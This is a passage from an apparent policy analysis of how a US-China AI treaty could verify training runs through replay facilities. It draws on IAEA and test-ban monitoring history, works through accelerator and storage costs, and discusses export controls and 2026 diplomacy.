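The right number of sites therefore depends on where the training happens. If each side did its large runs in a few declared data centres, it could put a closely guarded on-site environment in each. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run across many smaller data centres, with perhaps 5,000 accelerators in each, and that a treaty might have to monitor those too. Guarding an environment in every one could be impractical, in which case the parties would have to send encrypted records to a few shared sites or require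 large declared runs to stay in a small number of places.

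## Size, cost and time to build

However many sites the parties choose, they have to buy the AI accelerators and hire the staff before the training runs they want to check are long over. The nuclear analogy assumes that states can do this in time and at a bearable cost. The nuclear institutions show that this is possible, but the IAEA's new laboratory was ready about a year later than the agency had once expected, and the test-ban network is still incomplete.

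### The renewal of the Seibersdorf laboratories

In 2009 the IAEA started a project to replace its laboratory for nuclear material, which had been running for more than thirty years. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) describes the project, known as ECAS, as the largest capital investment in the IAEA's history. In 2011 the builders finished extending the clean laboratory to make room for a large mass spectrometer that measures single particles. They completed the new building for nuclear material in 2013, and a new main gate and office annex in 2015. Staff moved out of the old laboratory over two years without interrupting the analyses.

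The upgrades cost €77.16 million, of which 18 member states gave €56.08 million in voluntary contributions (IAEA figures), so ordinary dues would have covered only about a quarter. The upgrades let the agency analyse over 50% more nuclear material samples and cut the time for a plutonium analysis from 55 days to 35.

The new laboratory was authorised to operate in December 2015, although a fact sheet from the middle of the project gave the end of 2014 as the expected date for full operation (IAEA, 2012). The IAEA nevertheless says the project finished on time and on budget. A year's delay is modest for a building meant to last for decades, but it would matter more for a replay facility, because a developer can complete a large training run in a few months.

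The same fact sheet describes a laboratory with more capacity than it needed. IAEA and Japanese scientists jointly staff it inside the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, Japan. It could handle 350 samples a year with the plant fully running, but the plant wasn't fully running, and about 80 a year arrived. A replay facility might also stand partly idle if developers trained fewer large models than the treaty's drafters expected, and its chips would lose value while unused.

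### Two decades of tests before the test-ban treaty

The test-ban system took much longer to prepare. *The GSE Story*, a talk by one of the participants (Console, 2025), describes how two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after a 1973 meeting of experts in Geneva that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Over the next twenty years more than 50 countries took part, and every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement.

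The group tested its ideas in three large experiments. In 1984 analysts measured the arrival times of seismic waves on their own recordings and exchanged the numbers by telex. In the next test they also exchanged parts of the recordings. Its full-scale phase ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, according to a United Nations document. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the same data. North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that reconciling the results was so complicated that the group decided one centre would be better. Several clusters replaying one segment could have the same problem if their results only had to match within a tolerance.

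The third test therefore had a single prototype data centre, in Arlington. An American defence research agency built it, and it began receiving data in 1993. Bratt's *US Concept for a CTBT International Data Center* gives its staff as 27 in February 1994, none from abroad, and 49 in August 1995, ten of them from abroad. From January 1995 to February 2000 the centre issued a bulletin of seismic events for every day except one week in May 1995, when its database failed. In 2000 analysts were still rejecting about half of the events the software proposed, and had to add roughly a tenth of those in the final bulletin by hand.

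The United States had offered the prototype to the future treaty organisation during the negotiations. It handed over mainly software, in four releases, along with training and advice. The organisation in Vienna bought its own computers, and Austria approved about 36 million schillings (€2.6 million at the later fixed rate) to rebuild four floors for the new centre and its staff. American ownership of the original was tolerable because nothing in it stayed secret. The prototype's director said in *Prototype Center Paves Route for Monitoring Test Ban Treaty* (Porth, 1999) that "every state has the right to everything, including all the software".

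The first software release reached Vienna in May 1998. The second came a year later, after the American government had spent three months resolving export questions, according to the CTBTO history. On 20 February 2000 Vienna took over producing bulletins, at first for testing (CTBTO (2022)). Porth had expected the handover to finish by summer 2001, but the software deliveries continued until early 2002.

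Planners were far more optimistic about the stations. They wanted to finish the network within three years and badly underestimated the price of underwater microphones. At the end of 2025, 28 of the 321 planned stations were still uncertified.

The prototype was ready early because the experts had worked through years when no treaty was in sight. Governments had long objected to sharing continuous recordings, and when they dropped those objections in the early 1990s, the group already had procedures to build on. One rival could build a replay prototype in the same way, if the other could inspect all of it and make its own copy. The software would be easy to copy, but running it would also require accelerators, which are harder to export than a program.

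### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a developer declares a training run of $C = 5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, divided into $S$ equal segments, and the facility replays $n = 300$ of them. That is enough for a 95% chance of catching a developer who has falsified 1% of the record. Each accelerator delivers $f = 4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about what an H100 manages in practice, and the facility has $T = 90$ days, or 7.8 million seconds. It then needs

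$$N = \frac{C \times n / S}{f \times T}$$

accelerators. With 10,000 segments, the replay takes $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and about 4,800 accelerators. With 1,000,000 segments it takes a hundredth of that, and 48 would do. The original run would have occupied about 160,000 of the same accelerators for 90 days.

These figures cover only one cluster. Using three clusters that check each other would triple them, to about 14,500 accelerators in the larger case. Even if it ran without a break and never had to repeat work, the facility could audit only four such runs a year.

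The facility's size depends on the largest training run the treaty allows. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Auditing a run just below that limit would take about ten accelerators, even if the run were divided into only 10,000 segments. A strict treaty would therefore require much less hardware for each run checked than a permissive one.

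### Why shorter segments help, and what they cost

The chance of catching widespread cheating depends on how many segments the facility replays, not on their length, so the facility can be smaller if the segments are shorter. But the developer then has to record the model's state more often.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, and the training software stores 14 bytes for each, which hold the weight and the running averages it uses to calculate the next update. One saved state is then 14 terabytes. If the original run lasted 90 days, the two cases compare as follows.

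| | 10,000 segments | 1,000,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of a segment** | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| **Accelerators needed for the replay** | 4,800 | 48 |
| **Storage for all saved states** | 140 petabytes | 14 exabytes |
| **Average writing speed during training** | 18 gigabytes per second | 1.8 terabytes per second |

Saving a state every eight seconds looks impractical. A developer whose training is deterministic could instead save one every 13 minutes, record only hashes in between, and recompute the starting states of the segments the verifying party chose. Recomputing them for 300 segments would take about 32 hours on the original cluster and would move most of the work from the facility to the developer, who already has the machines.

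There is also a limit to how short the segments can be. If every update uses 50 million tokens, the whole run has about 1.7 million updates, so a million segments would contain fewer than two updates each. Segments shorter than one update would require the developer to commit to intermediate results within the update as well.

Shorter segments also make one kind of fraud harder to catch. A developer might secretly train a model elsewhere and splice its weights into the declared record at a single point. Only one segment would then be false, however long the secret training had run. If the facility replayed 300 segments chosen at random, its chance of including the false one would be 3% with 10,000 segments in total and 0.03% with a million. The facility could improve its chances by also replaying the segments in which the weights changed most, since a splice would probably cause an unusually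 large jump.

The model's size may set a higher minimum than the formula does. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 14-terabyte state takes 175 of them. Developers usually spread each copy of a large model over more accelerators than that, to leave room for intermediate values. If the developer used 1,024 per copy and the facility had to reproduce that parallel layout physically, the facility would need 1,024 too. It would then finish the million-segment audit in about four days and could start another. Having one device do the work of many in turn, as Gensyn does in its audits, could lower the minimum, but moving such a large model in and out of memory would be slow.

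### The price of the hardware

The whole ECAS budget would cover 4,800 accelerators only if each cost at most €16,000, including its share of the servers and network. A realistic price is probably higher. At an assumed €40,000 each, the accelerators would cost about €193 million, two and a half times as much as the Seibersdorf renewal, which also paid for buildings. At that price, a facility with 1,024 accelerators would cost about €41 million to equip, and one with 48 about €2 million.

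The IAEA has also spent €41 million over three years on a new information system for its safeguards department (IAEA (2018)), the same as the assumed price of the 1,024 accelerators. The accelerators therefore seem affordable for major powers that have signed a treaty, especially if developers record their runs in short segments. Guards, secure buildings and well-paid engineers might well cost more than the chips in a small facility.

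But a replay facility would have to keep replacing its accelerators. The old nuclear material laboratory at Seibersdorf was in service for about four decades. If its successor lasts as long, its €77 million cost comes to about €2 million a year. Replacing €193 million worth of accelerators every five years would cost about €39 million a year.

Chips also become outdated before they wear out. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. By then developers would be training on newer chips, which the facility would also need.

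The International Data Centre has faced a milder version of this problem. Starting in mid-2005, it spent five years replacing all its data-processing computers and adapting its software to the new ones (CTBTO). It could then retire the old machines because a seismic bulletin does not depend on exactly how a processor rounds numbers, but a replay facility might have to keep its old accelerators running.

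The facility might also need a separate stock of accelerators for each party. A mass spectrometer can measure uranium from any country, but an American accelerator may not exactly reproduce a run made on Chinese ones. If each side introduced a new generation every two years and records could be checked for six years, the facility would maintain about six kinds of accelerator at once. Most of them would be idle at any given time. Emulators could replace some of the oldest if the parties accepted very slow replays.

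### Export controls on a neutral host

A neutral host might not be allowed to buy the chips. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department announced that, from 19 November, exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Head Topics, the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in third countries, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

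A replay facility in Singapore would run Chinese code on American accelerators, which is much like what the rule is meant to prevent. The facility would presumably not qualify for the exemption if an international organisation owned it. Austria isn't among the five countries, but a possible host could evidently lose easy access to chips within days. China has threatened countermeasures against the new rule and could restrict its own accelerators in return.

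The three-month delay to the data centre's software in 1999 was minor by comparison, because the US government wanted Vienna to have it. A treaty would need a standing exemption for the facility, covering replacements and spare parts as well as the first purchase. Otherwise, either government could slowly disable the facility by refusing licences. The on-site design avoids some of this problem because each party could bring its own chips. But an American cluster inside a Chinese data centre would still have to cross the border.

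### What governments and companies had done by late November 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

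Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

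All of these are declared intentions. An incident channel could help two governments explain an accident to each other, and talks about testing might introduce some of the engineers who would one day have to agree on a replay. But neither requires a government to open any training records.

Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. A treaty limiting training runs would be regulation of this kind. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

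Neither government has much of an institution to build on. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article by Lee and Hedlin, puts the annual budget of the main American federal centre for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has no specialised central body of this kind. At the price assumed above, the American centre's entire budget would buy a few hundred accelerators.

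American companies have made their own promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord does not require companies to report those problems to a regulator and seems to leave most of the testing to them. These commitments fall well short of letting a rival state's inspectors replay a training run.

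The working pieces of a replay system, such as Gensyn's model and Cankaya's emulator, are small and come mostly from researchers and one company. Without waiting for a treaty, American and Chinese laboratories could each replay the same published training run on their own machines and compare hashes. This would expose no secrets and require no export licence for chips. The seismologists started similarly, by sending a list of numbers by telex.
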